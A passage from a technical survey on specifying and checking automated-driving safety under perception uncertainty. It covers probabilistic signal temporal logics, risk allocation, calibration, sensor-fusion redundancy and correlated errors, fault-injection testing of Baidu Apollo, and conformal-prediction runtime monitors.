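The total risk can be divided unequally among the 20 steps. Suppose the car comes close to the pedestrian in only two steps and is at least 30 m away in the other 18. The two close steps could each receive 0.0045, and the others could share the remaining 0.001. The car then needs an estimated distance of at least 12.6 m in the close steps and 13.9 m in the others, which it already exceeds. The total risk is still 0.01, but the car can pass 0.7 m closer than with equal shares.

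Jha and colleagues automate this risk allocation. Their algorithm first gives each constraint an equal share of the risk and computes a path. It then takes some of the risk from constraints that do not affect the path, divides it among those that do, and computes a new path. It repeats this step until the improvement falls below 1 percent. If the car can pass an obstacle on either side, the algorithm keeps the side chosen in the first solution, so it may miss a better path on the other. In a simulated map with a total risk of 0.01, the final path was 6 percent shorter than the path with equal shares. The calculation took 119 seconds, which is far too long for a moving car.

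In their other simulations, Jha and colleagues computed a plan for each task and then tested it with random trials. The results show how cautious equal shares are.

| Simulated task | Permitted risk | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|
| Going around an obstacle on an uncertain map | 0.001 | No violations in 10,000 trials |
| The same task with a higher permitted risk | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| Passing a truck that may change lanes | 0.015 | 0.0004 |

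In the last two rows, the measured risk was about 12 and 38 times lower than the permitted risk. The truck task also shows why a yes-or-no requirement fails. If the truck changes lanes while the car is right beside it, the car cannot prevent an accident, so it can pass only by accepting some risk and keeping that risk small by passing quickly.

In a fourth simulation, the car had to use the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. It went ahead of the oncoming traffic, but waited when the uncertainty about that traffic's speed was ten times as large.

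The random trials drew the positions of the map's walls and obstacles from the same Gaussian distributions that the planner used. They therefore confirm that the mathematics keeps the risk below the limit if the beliefs are right, but provide no evidence that a real perception system's beliefs would be right.

### The other PrSTL

*Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Yoo and Belta, 2015) uses the name PrSTL for a different logic. This logic calculates the probability of a whole formula and can then compare it with a threshold. For "always", it multiplies the probabilities of the individual steps. For "eventually", it multiplies the steps' probabilities of failure and subtracts the product from 1.

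Suppose the distance is sufficient with probability 0.99 at each of 20 steps. Sadigh and Kapoor's "always at least 0.99" is then true, but Yoo and Belta's "always" has a probability of 0.99²⁰, about 0.82, and fails the same threshold. Both logics are called PrSTL, so an engineer who reads "PrSTL, 0.99" in a safety document needs to know which one it refers to.

Yoo and Belta's version limits the risk over the whole period, as a passenger might expect. But the multiplication is correct only if the steps are independent, and perception errors often last for many frames. Yoo and Belta leave the dependent case to future work.

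They tested the logic on a simulated drone with a noisy camera that had to find two people, first "Tom" and then "Jerry". After 10 minutes Tom was in view, but the camera failed to detect him. The drone updated its belief with Bayes' theorem, which allows for missed detections, and found him after 29 minutes. It found Jerry after 37 minutes. Choosing a command took 6.25 seconds on average and almost 35 seconds at worst.

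### Intervals when the error has a limit

A simpler method gives each quantity a range and uses no probabilities. In interval STL, which Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan introduced in 2023, the robustness is also a range. The behaviour satisfies the formula if the whole range is positive and violates it if the whole range is negative. If the range includes both positive and negative values, the result is undecided.

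In the earlier example, the object list gave distances of 15, 13, 12 and 10.5 m when the true distances were 14, 12, 11 and 9 m. The ordinary check of "always at least 10 m" returned +0.5 and raised no alarm. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 1.5 m, the last true distance could be anywhere from 9 to 12 m, so the robustness of the formula is between −1 and 2. The result is undecided because this range, which contains the true value of −1, includes both negative and positive values. A car designed to be cautious would brake when the result is undecided.

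This requires a strict limit on the error, as a perception contract does. In *pacSTL*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2025) replace the limit with sets learned from data. For a ship that must avoid another vessel, they simulated the other vessel's movement 1,500 times and fitted a set around its possible states at each of five moments in the next 2.5 seconds. They then ran another 1,500 simulations to measure how often the vessel left these reachable sets. An optimiser finds the lowest and highest robustness that any state in the sets could produce.

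Like Peper and colleagues' guarantee, this one contains two probabilities. If none of the 1,500 test runs leaves a set, at least 98.6 percent of future runs will stay inside it, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹. For whole formulas, the first probability was about 96 percent on average for the vessel and 86 percent for a simulated quadrotor. Both figures also depend on an assumption about which moments determine the ends of the robustness range. The assumption held in all 150,000 quadrotor samples, but in as few as 85 percent of samples for some states of the vessel. The ranges contained the robustness of every sample, so they were wider than necessary.

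Because the sets describe only the other vessel's movement, engineers can change the formula without collecting new data. Checking a formula took 82 milliseconds on average. Dietrich and colleagues also tested pacSTL on two physical models, a 1 m tugboat and a 2.6 m drillship, in an area of about 4 by 7 m. A motion-capture system supplied both vessels' positions, so the tests covered uncertainty about where a vessel would go but not about whether a camera or radar had detected it.

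### Ranking rules that conflict

C2TL and both versions of PrSTL combine all requirements into one formula, even when the car cannot satisfy them all. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) ranks the rules instead. Each rule has a measure of how badly the car violates it, a method for turning the possible violations into a single risk, and a threshold below which the risk is acceptable. A less important rule affects which trajectory is chosen only when the more important rules do not decide it.

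In the paper's example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 m ahead. There is a small chance that one will step into the road, and this chance grows if the car slows down, because someone may think the car is giving way. The measure for a collision is the square of the impact speed.

| Action | Chance that someone steps out | Squared speed in a collision | Other rules violated |
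|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at 15 m/s | 0.1% | 225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | No collision | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Move over by 1 m | 0.1% | No collision | Lane keeping |

If the highest acceptable probability of a collision is 0.1 percent, the best action is to keep going. If the limit is any lower, the car must brake hard or move over, depending on whether it may deviate 1 m from the lane. A chance constraint is therefore a special case of this method that counts collisions but ignores their severity.

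Which action looks better depends on how risk is measured. The average violation is 0.225 for keeping going and 1.75 for slowing gently, almost eight times as high. In the worst 0.1 percent of cases, however, the average is 225 for keeping going and 175 for slowing, so slowing looks better. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no action is best under every measure and threshold.

The example is hypothetical, with four actions and four scenarios. It also leaves out oncoming traffic, although Wongpiromsarn took the idea from an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road. The method makes the reasons for a decision explicit, but the decision still depends on which dangers the designers included.

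### When the stated uncertainty is wrong

All the calculations with beliefs assume that the beliefs are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. They are not calibrated if, for example, the perception system reports a standard deviation of 1 m but the real one is 2 m.

| Estimated distance | Stated risk of being closer than 10 m | Real risk |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 m | 1% | 12% |
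| 13.3 m | 0.05% | 5% |

The stricter requirement is affected more: its real risk is 100 times the stated one. The union bound over 20 steps is then 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. Evaluating the formula does not reveal the problem, because the program uses the stated standard deviation.

Jha and colleagues treat the estimation of uncertainty as a separate problem. Sadigh and Kapoor instead rely on beliefs improving as data arrive. In one of their simulations, a drone had to fly under a ceiling at an unknown position. Its first belief was so wrong that the planned path went through the ceiling, but new sensor data corrected the belief in time. This approach works only if the sensors detect the obstacle before the vehicle reaches it.

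Engineers can also test calibration on labelled recordings. They collect all the moments with a stated risk of 1 percent, count how often the pedestrian was too close, and widen the stated uncertainty if it happened more than 1 percent of the time. Even when the overall rate matches, the risk can be much higher than stated in some conditions. If nine tenths of the moments are in daylight with a real risk of 0.1 percent and the rest are at night with a real risk of 9.1 percent, the average is exactly 1 percent. Engineers therefore need to check calibration separately in each context that affects perception. Conformal prediction can add margins without assuming that errors follow a bell curve, but it also depends on new data resembling the old.

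### Errors that do not follow a bell curve

A tracker may occasionally match a pedestrian with the wrong person. If this happens in 0.5 percent of frames and the pedestrian is then 10 m closer than estimated, the risk at an estimated distance of 13.3 m is at least 0.5 percent, ten times the 0.05 percent calculated from the bell curve. Adding another metre to the margin would hardly reduce this risk.

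Sadigh and Kapoor reply that standard methods can approximate many other distributions by Gaussian ones. This is reasonable for a distribution with a single peak, but if a pedestrian will end up on either the left or the right kerb, the fitted Gaussian is centred on the road between them, where she will not be. *Efficient Hybrid Hard–Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) keeps such possibilities separate and looks for one set of commands that is robust to all of them.

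Engineers could also avoid assuming that the distribution is a bell curve. A general inequality then gives a safe margin for any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, but the margin is very large. With a standard deviation of 1 m, the estimated distance must be 20 m instead of 12.3 m for a risk of 1 percent, and 55 m instead of 13.3 m for a risk of 0.05 percent. Much of the practical appeal of these logics therefore depends on the bell-curve assumption.

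Beliefs about an object's class need a different form from beliefs about numerical quantities, because "pedestrian" and "cyclist" are categories. In *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues write temporal-logic tasks for robots over landmarks whose positions and classes are both uncertain. The landmarks are stationary, unlike most objects that matter to a car.

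### Objects without a belief

If the perception system misses a pedestrian completely, the object list contains no belief about that person. A chance constraint on every listed object is therefore satisfied, just as the ordinary formula was.

Unlike a belief about listed objects, a belief about places can account for people who are missing from the object list. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that someone is in a certain strip of road, and the detector finds 90 percent of the people in view and never reports anyone who isn't there. After one frame with no detection, Bayes' theorem lowers the probability to about 0.5 percent. If a parked van hides the strip, the detector could not have found anyone there, so the probability stays at 5 percent. The first case meets the requirement "the strip is empty with probability at least 0.99", but the second violates it, so the car has to slow down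 beside the van even though the object list is empty.

Yoo and Belta's drone used such a belief, so it could keep searching for Tom after missing him. But the drone was given the number of people to look for in advance, which isn't possible for a car. Someone also has to choose the initial probability, here 5 percent, which should be higher outside a school than on a motorway. If the detector misses a person because of dark clothing, further frames with no detection are much weaker evidence of an empty road than the calculation suggests.

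### Choosing the threshold

The published examples use very different thresholds. Sadigh and Kapoor accepted a risk of 20 percent at each step for the right turn, and Jha and colleagues accepted 1.5 percent for passing the truck. Both are demonstrations, and neither paper derives its threshold from an acceptable accident rate. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could specify the ranked rules and designers could then add risk measures and thresholds. This would make the choice of thresholds public but would not settle what they should be.

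A risk threshold that seems strict for each step can be far too lax over a whole drive. At ten steps a second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 steps. To keep the risk of coming too close below 1 percent for the whole hour, the union bound allows a risk of about 0.00000028 per step. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m, this requires an estimated distance of 15.0 m, only 2.7 m more than the original 12.3 m. This small difference is misleading because it depends on the extreme end of the curve, where engineers have the least data. To confirm such a low risk directly with 95 percent confidence, they would need almost 11 million independent labelled moments without a violation.

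## What should be required of sensor fusion?

Sensor fusion produces the standard deviations and class probabilities in a belief, so a requirement on fusion has to cover the stated uncertainty as well as the objects. *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2020) argues that perception can meet its safety requirements only with redundant sensors, but it is hard to specify how much redundancy a car needs.

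### Four decisions about one pedestrian

Suppose the camera reports a pedestrian about 39 m ahead, the lidar returns a small group of points at 38.6 m, and the radar registers movement 38 m away. Fusion must determine whether these reports concern one object, whether that object exists, what class it has and how it is moving. Engineers can check each of these results on labelled recordings. The limits in this table are invented.

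| Decision | Possible error | Checkable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Same object? | Two people side by side become one entry | Within 50 m, at most 1 entry in 1,000 merges two objects or duplicates one |
| Existence | A missed pedestrian, or a "ghost" that isn't there | Separate limits on misses and ghosts; of entries with existence probability 0.9, about 90% are real |
| Class | A cyclist appears as a pedestrian | Of entries with pedestrian probability 0.85, about 85% are pedestrians |
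| Motion | The position is wrong by 1 m, with a stated standard deviation of 0.3 m | Errors in position and velocity pass a statistical test against the stated uncertainty |

A wrong answer to one question can cause a wrong answer to the next. If the lidar is misaligned and its points lie 2 m from the pedestrian's position in the camera data, fusion may treat one person as two objects. Each object is then detected by only one sensor, so the software may discard both.

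For existence, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German overview of how to validate perception, convert probabilities into hourly rates:

`misses per hour = P(miss) × P(object present) / Δt`

P(miss) is the probability that fusion reports nothing when an object is present, and Δt is how long, in hours, an error must last before it matters. If Δt is half a second and an object is always present, a miss probability of one in a million means a miss about every 139 hours.

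### Does the stated uncertainty match the error?

The usual test for tracking filters is the normalized estimation error squared (NEES), which *Evaluation of Robust Point Set Registration Applied to Automotive Doppler Radar* (2022) credits to Bar-Shalom and Li:

`NEES = eᵀ P⁻¹ e`

The vector e is the difference between the estimated and true states, and P is the covariance that the filter reports. If the errors in different directions are uncorrelated, one computes the score by dividing each error by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them. Suppose a pedestrian's estimated position is wrong by 0.6 m along the road and 0.2 m across it, and the filter reports standard deviations of 0.3 m and 0.2 m. The score is (0.6/0.3)² + (0.2/0.2)² = 4 + 1 = 5.

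According to *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020), the score follows a chi-squared distribution if all the assumptions of a Kalman filter (the standard tracking algorithm) hold. The mean of that distribution is the number of estimated quantities, which here is 2. A single score of 5 is weak evidence that the filter is inaccurate, because 95 percent of an accurate filter's scores lie between 0.05 and 7.4. But the average over 100 independent moments should lie between about 1.6 and 2.4.

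A filter can fail this test badly. In a simulation of drone tracking, *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) found an average of 23.29 where the expected value was 4, so the filter's stated covariance was about six times too small. No measurement noise setting corrected this, because the filter did not account for occasional large angle errors or for correlations between directions.

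Passing a NEES test is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as in any calibration check, an average over day and night can hide opposite errors. *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (2024) mentions another drawback, that NEES penalises optimism and pessimism unequally. Where the expected score is 2, a filter that reports half the true standard deviation averages 8, while one that reports twice the true standard deviation averages 0.5. For a car, this imbalance is arguably an advantage, since overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence.

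NEES requires the true position. A related score, the normalized innovation squared (NIS), doesn't, because it compares each new measurement with the filter's prediction of it. However, the NIS can remain normal when a sensor has a constant error. If the lidar has turned by one degree on its mounting, a pedestrian 40 m away appears 0.7 m to the side in every sweep, and the filter's predictions shift along with the measurements.

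### Three sensors and a vote

Suppose each of three sensors misses a pedestrian 1 percent of the time, and fusion accepts an object if at least two sensors report it. The fused list then misses the pedestrian whenever two or three sensors do. If their errors are independent, the probability is:

`3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,   or about 0.03%`

Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses come from one shared cause, such as heavy spray, that affects all three at once. This happens 0.1 percent of the time, and each sensor misses the pedestrian for its own reasons another 0.9 percent of the time:

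`0.001 + 3 × 0.009² ≈ 0.00124,   or about 0.12%`

Each sensor still meets the requirement "miss at most 1 percent", but the fused list misses four times as many pedestrians. Reducing the separate misses to a tenth would only lower the fused rate from 0.12 to 0.10 percent, because the shared cause would remain. Engineers therefore need a requirement on the fused list, or a limit on shared failures in addition to the limits on each sensor.

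Some conditions affect sensors separately. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while the radar continues to measure distances, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers independence a reasonable assumption in such cases. The assumption can fail when software freezes or delays the data before fusion, or when wrong calibration shifts positions while each sensor still appears healthy.

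The design of the fusion software can also create dependence. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that combining camera, radar and lidar in a single channel provides overlapping views but no independence, because the software relies on all three to build an accurate picture. If there is mud on the camera lens, the software may no longer interpret the scene correctly. A separate subsystem that can drive safely with only radar and lidar would not have this weakness.

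### How dependent are the errors?

Engineers have a strong incentive to assume that sensor errors are independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimate that direct statistical proof of better-than-human perception would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost more than a trillion euros. Proving it by testing redundant sensors one at a time takes far less data, but only if their errors seldom coincide.

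Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, calculate how much this condition affects the testing required. They measure the dependence between sensors' errors with a correlation coefficient ρ. When errors are rare, ρ is approximately the probability that one sensor errs given that another has. The table shows how long a sensor must run without an error in testing before engineers can conclude, with 95 percent probability, that a two-of-three vote makes at most one error in 10 million hours.

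| Correlation ρ | Test driving |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 hours |
| 1 (fully dependent) | 19.2 million hours |

Berk and colleagues chose these values of ρ for a synthetic case study rather than estimating them from sensor data. They expect that demonstrating a low correlation would require more testing. Proving on the road that joint errors are rare enough again takes millions of hours, because with a two-of-three vote every joint error is a failure of the fused output. Engineers could count milder, more frequent errors instead, but they would have to assume that serious errors coincide equally often.

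Even a known correlation does not fully determine the fused error rate. In the pedestrian example, ρ is about 0.1 and the fused list misses 0.12 percent of pedestrians. The main statistical model in Berk and colleagues' paper gives 0.29 percent for the same ρ, because it assumes that two sensors often fail together while the third works. Berk and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 overview that the model cannot represent some extreme kinds of dependence.

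Gottschalk and colleagues measured dependence between the errors of neural networks that classify small images of letters, digits and objects. Even networks with different designs and separate training data had an error correlation of about 0.60. With this correlation, the same model gives a fused miss rate of 0.90 percent for three sensors that each miss 1 percent, so voting is barely better than using one sensor. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation but did not make the errors independent. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. These were small academic datasets, so the 0.60 figure does not apply to a camera and a radar on a car.

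The 2018 overview also describes a way to learn sensors' error rates from fleet data without labels. If five sensors observe the same area and each either reports an object or does not, there are 32 possible patterns of reports. The method estimates the error rates that best explain how often each pattern occurs. A sensor that often disagrees with the other four is probably wrong. But a pedestrian whom all five miss produces the same pattern as an empty road. The method therefore works only if engineers have chosen a suitable model of how the sensors' errors depend on each other in advance.

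Tests on real data gave mixed results. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) compared the method's estimates for five sensors with labelled data and found that they had the right order of magnitude. In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023), Kryda, Qiu and colleagues obtained close estimates on Waymo's public dataset, but these were not robust to changes in the method's parameters. These results are far from the precision needed to distinguish a correlation of 0.0001 from zero.

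### When the sensors disagree

Sensor fusion can use voting rules other than two-of-three. Suppose each sensor misses 1 percent of objects and falsely reports an object in 1 percent of empty scenes, with all errors independent.

| Sensors that must report the object | Objects missed | Empty scenes with a ghost |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |

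Accepting any single report produces 100 times as many ghosts as a two-of-three vote, and a ghost can trigger emergency braking. With the shared cause from the earlier example, this rule also misses 0.1 percent of objects, a thousand times the figure in the table, so its benefit is smaller than the table indicates. Fusion needs separate limits on misses and ghosts, because it can easily meet one limit by making the other error more common.

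A vote also gives every sensor the same weight in all conditions, although light and weather change which one is more reliable. Suppose the camera reports a pedestrian, the lidar reports nothing, and the prior probability of a pedestrian is 5 percent. Day and night, the lidar detects 90 percent of pedestrians and falsely reports one 1 percent of the time when none is present. The camera detects 95 percent by day, with the same false-detection rate as the lidar, but only 60 percent at night, with a false-detection rate of 5 percent. If the errors are independent, Bayes' theorem gives a 34 percent probability of a pedestrian by day and 6 percent at night.

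A car that may keep its speed only if the road is at least 99 percent likely to be empty has to slow down in both cases. At night, 94 of every 100 slowdowns would be unnecessary. Engineers could lower the required probability, but the car would then fail to slow down in some of the six cases where a pedestrian is present. Better fusion cannot remove this trade-off if the sensors provide no further information, though new readings a moment later may help.

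Berk and colleagues point out that a camera at night or a dirty lidar can leave the car with fewer working sensors than assumed in the calculation. If the camera finds nothing at night, a two-of-three vote requires both remaining sensors to report the pedestrian, and the miss rate rises from 0.03 percent to about 2 percent. They suggest restricting when the car may drive itself, adding lights and sensor cleaning, or recalculating the requirements for periods with fewer working sensors. Fusion can also change how much it relies on a sensor. *Evaluation of Novel Safety Concepts for Automotive Perception in Real World Environments* describes a platform with radar, lidar and cameras that adjusts the range of confidence it treats as reliable. Its developers tested this on a drive from a parking area into bright sunlight.

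### Safe reports and precise reports

Toben (2010), in *A Formal Model of Reliable Sensor Perception*, separates two qualities that a single error rate mixes together. The model uses a mathematical order to relate the true situation to the reported one, and derives a hierarchy of safety and precision requirements from it. A simple way to picture this is to order reports by how many possibilities they leave open. Suppose a pedestrian is on the crossing:

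| Report | Safe? | Precise? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian" | Yes | Yes |
| "Pedestrian or cyclist" | Yes | Partly |
| "Anything or nothing" | Yes | No |
| "Empty" | No | Yes |

Here, a report is safe if it does not exclude the truth. If the camera reports "pedestrian or cyclist" and the lidar reports "pedestrian or post", fusion can keep only "pedestrian", the one possibility they share. The result is more precise than either report, and it is safe if both of them were. But if one sensor wrongly reports "empty", the two reports share no possibility.

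Toben also analyses probabilistic sensors and fusion based on evidence theory, which can assign weight to "don't know" as well as to definite answers. Suppose the camera gives 0.9 to "pedestrian" and 0.1 to "don't know", while the lidar gives 0.8 to "empty" and 0.2 to "don't know". The two definite answers contradict each other, with a combined weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The theory's standard rule discards this contradictory weight and rescales the rest, which gives 64 percent for "pedestrian", 29 percent for "empty" and 7 percent for "don't know". These percentages don't show how strongly the sensors disagreed, so engineers could require fusion to report the 0.72 as well.

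Fusion that degrades gracefully loses capability gradually when sensors fail or the weather changes, instead of stopping altogether. *A Formal Approach for the Design of a Dependable Perception System* models such fusion with a coloured probabilistic time Petri net. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. In this type, tokens also carry data, and the steps have durations and probabilities. For example, one step might take 80 milliseconds to combine camera and lidar data into an object with 95 percent confidence. If snow disables the lidar, another step might combine camera and radar data with 80 percent confidence.

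Engineers specify the safety requirement as a confidence level, and an algorithm searches the net's reachable states for solutions that meet it. A safety module in the car can then use these solutions to reconfigure fusion while the car is driving. If the requirement were 90 percent, the snow configuration in the example would not meet it, and the car would need another combination of sensors or a less demanding task. The analysis depends on the confidence figures engineers put into the net, so an unrecognised shared cause would make its results too optimistic.

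### A proof for some scenes and tests for the rest

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic emergency braking system that makes three estimates of the distance to the vehicle ahead, from radar, a laser sensor and a camera system. The radar manufacturer guarantees accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser sensor manufacturer guarantees it if there is no rain or snow. The camera system has no guarantee. The braking system fuses the three estimates by taking their median.

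If both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. Suppose the true distance is 30 m and the radar and laser sensor, each accurate to within 0.5 m, report 29.7 m and 30.4 m. The median is 30.4 m if the camera reports 55 m and 29.7 m if it reports 5 m. This argument does not use error rates or assume independence.

Vin and colleagues then follow the distance through the whole car:

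1. Perception reports the distance to within a stated error.
2. If the reported distance is too short, the controller brakes fully.
3. Full braking slows the car by at least a stated amount.
4. Together, these steps keep the car far enough from the vehicle ahead.

They proved properties of the median and the controller in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They assumed that the brakes succeed with a probability of at least 99 percent, which a manufacturer could establish by separate tests. In the 35 percent of simulated scenes where both sensor guarantees applied, the proof covered perception, so the whole testing budget could go to the other 65 percent.

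| After 8 hours of testing | Minimum probability of keeping the distance |
|---|---|
| Testing alone for perception | 91.55% |
| Proof for 35% of scenes, tests for the rest | 94.59% |

Both figures have 99.8 percent confidence and describe the same car. The proof let Vin and colleagues establish more about the car's safety in the same time, but did not make the car itself safer. They got a better result in 15 minutes with the proof than in 8 hours without it. In a second study, a simulated drone flew along a wall using satellite navigation and a camera-based position estimate. The proof covered 53 percent of scenes and raised the minimum from 99.61 to 99.81 percent. Vin and colleagues spent considerable time writing the car's Lean proofs by hand, while the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes.

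The sensors in both studies are simple simulations. The radar fails by reporting too large a distance, and the laser sensor by reporting too small a one. If both fail at once, the median is therefore usually the camera's value, which has only a little simulated noise. If two sensors failed in the same direction, the median would be wrong too. All three sensors always measure one vehicle that is known to exist, so the example also leaves out half of what fusion must decide, which is whether measurements come from the same object and whether that object exists.

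### Deliberate faults in Baidu Apollo

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a complete driving system, Baidu's Apollo, which mainly fuses camera and lidar data. Their method, FADE, simulates 16 camera faults, 8 lidar faults, and combinations with a shared cause, such as a strong light that dazzles both sensors. It runs each scenario with and without the fault, and attributes a violation to the fault only if the car was safe without it. Violations include collisions, blocking other road users, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination.

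For each fault, Tian and colleagues used 100 scenarios and repeated the experiment ten times. A search algorithm varied the details of the fault, such as the angle of a tilted sensor, to find the most harmful versions.

| Fault | Average violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Camera: mist on the lens | 0.2 |
| Camera: tilted | 0.6 |
| Camera: raindrops on the lens | 10.2 |
| Camera: overexposed | 28.1 |
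| Camera: broken lens | 34.2 |
| Lidar: electronic noise | 51.0 |
| Lidar: dazzled by strong light | 65.7 |
| Lidar: covered by rain, snow or mud | 85.8 |
| Lidar: tilted | 95.0 |

Tilting the camera did almost no harm, but tilting the lidar caused violations in nearly every scenario. Apollo relies on the lidar for the positions of obstacles, and the camera mainly contributes their class and other visual information. Berk and colleagues would call these sensors complementary rather than redundant, because redundant sensors must supply the same kind of information. The camera therefore can't correct a lidar that puts a pedestrian in the wrong place. When a fault tinted the camera image yellow, Apollo mistook a yellow light for green and drove through, and the lidar couldn't correct the colour.

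FADE searches for harmful versions of each fault, so its violation counts don't estimate how often a car with such a fault would fail on the road. The counts also depend on how severe the simulated faults can be. For example, rain on the camera and lidar together caused 38.7 violations, while the more general covering of the lidar alone caused 85.8.

Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce violations on a real vehicle running Apollo. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved or tilted the lidar, and shone a bright torch at the sensors. They used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. For each fault, they selected ten violations from the simulations and repeated the selection five times.

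| Fault | Violations reproduced |
|---|---|
| Camera: lens partly covered | 60% |
| Camera: specks on the lens | 62% |
| Lidar: moved | 80% |
| Lidar: tilted | 82% |
| Camera and lidar: strong light | 92% |

The fault with a shared cause was the easiest to reproduce. About four in ten simulated violations from camera faults did not occur on the real vehicle. Tian and colleagues selected only cases that had failed in simulation, so the tests could reveal false alarms but not dangerous faults that the simulator had missed. They also left out any fault that would have damaged a sensor, including the broken lens, which had caused more violations than any other camera fault.

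## How can a car check an uncertain specification while driving?

A fault that nobody tested for may first occur on the road. A runtime monitor, a program that checks a specification while the car drives, could still warn the car in time for it to slow down. But the monitor has the same problem as the planner, because the specification refers to distances and speeds while the sensors supply images and other raw data.

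A monitor that reads the object list, as PerceMon does, cannot check the distance to a pedestrian missing from the list. A monitor can instead use its own neural network to estimate distances from images, but these estimates will sometimes be wrong. Interval STL can handle the errors if engineers know a strict limit on them, which they rarely do for a neural network. Conformal prediction replaces this limit with a margin calculated from measured errors.

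### The 961st smallest error

Suppose engineers have 1,066 recorded cases in which they know the true distance to a pedestrian. For each case, they note by how much the network overestimated the distance. They count underestimates as zero, because only an overestimate can hide a danger. They then sort the errors by size and look for a margin that will cover the error in a new case at least 90 percent of the time. With n cases and an error allowance of α, the margin's position in the sorted list is:

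`(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up  =  1,067 × 0.9, rounded up  =  961`

The margin is therefore the 961st smallest error. If the new case comes from the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,067 places in the combined ranking. The probability that its error falls within the margin is therefore at least 961/1,067, or just over 90 percent.

Suppose the 961st smallest error is 2 m and the requirement is a distance of at least 10 m. If the network estimates 14 m, the monitor subtracts this 2 m margin and certifies at least 12 m, so the verdict is "safe". If the network estimates 11 m, the monitor can certify only 9 m, so the verdict is "uncertain". The calculation does not assume that errors follow a bell curve, and it works for any network, though an inaccurate network gets a large margin.

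The 90 percent is an average over the sets of calibration cases that engineers might have collected. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calibrated an image classifier 1,000 times, each time with a different random set of 1,000 images. Coverage averaged 90.1 percent, but only 54.7 percent of the sets gave at least 90 percent coverage. Engineers who want 90 percent confidence that their own set reaches the target can use a larger margin. With 1,066 cases, one correction that Long and colleagues describe sets the margin at the 996th smallest error.

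The number of cases also limits how small the allowance can be. With 1,066 errors, the smallest allowance is about 0.09 percent, which requires using the largest error. A stricter allowance requires more data.

### One calibration for a family of formulas

A margin calibrated for one formula does not automatically apply to another, and engineers may change the requirements after building the monitor. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents two monitors that can check many formulas without retraining. The formulas concern only the past (for example, "the front clearance has been sufficient for the last four steps"), so the monitors do not have to predict what other road users will do.

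Both monitors use a network that condenses recent images into 128 numbers. The rolling monitor uses these numbers to estimate seven current quantities, including clearances in several directions, then stores the estimates and combines them over time. The semantic monitor uses the numbers to directly estimate the robustness of 70 simple formulas. Each formula applies "always" or "eventually" to one of the seven quantities over one of five time windows (2 × 7 × 5 = 70).

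Engineers can join these simple formulas with "and" and "or". The robustness of an "and" is the smaller of the two values, and the robustness of an "or" is the larger. For example, suppose two simple formulas have true robustness values of 3 and 1, and the monitor has certified lower bounds of 2 and 0.5. The "and" then has a true robustness of 1 and a lower bound of 0.5, while the "or" has a true robustness of 3 and a lower bound of 2.

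| Formula | True robustness | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 |
| A or B | 3 | 2 |

If the bounds for A and B are correct, so are the bounds for every combination. Engineers therefore need to calibrate only once. They scale the errors of the simple formulas to make them comparable, then use the largest one in each case. The family excludes "not" because it would turn a lower bound into an upper one.

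This shared margin has to cover the least accurately estimated quantity, even for formulas that do not mention it. Hoxha and colleagues therefore also calculate a smaller margin for each formula from the stored calibration errors, without new data. Their published results use these smaller margins, each of which certifies only its own formula.

### Adding the margin before or after combining time steps

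The rolling monitor subtracts its margin from every estimate before combining them over time. Suppose the requirement is that the clearance has always been sufficient, and these are the values at four steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True clearance | 14 m | 12 m | 11 m | 9 m | 9 m |
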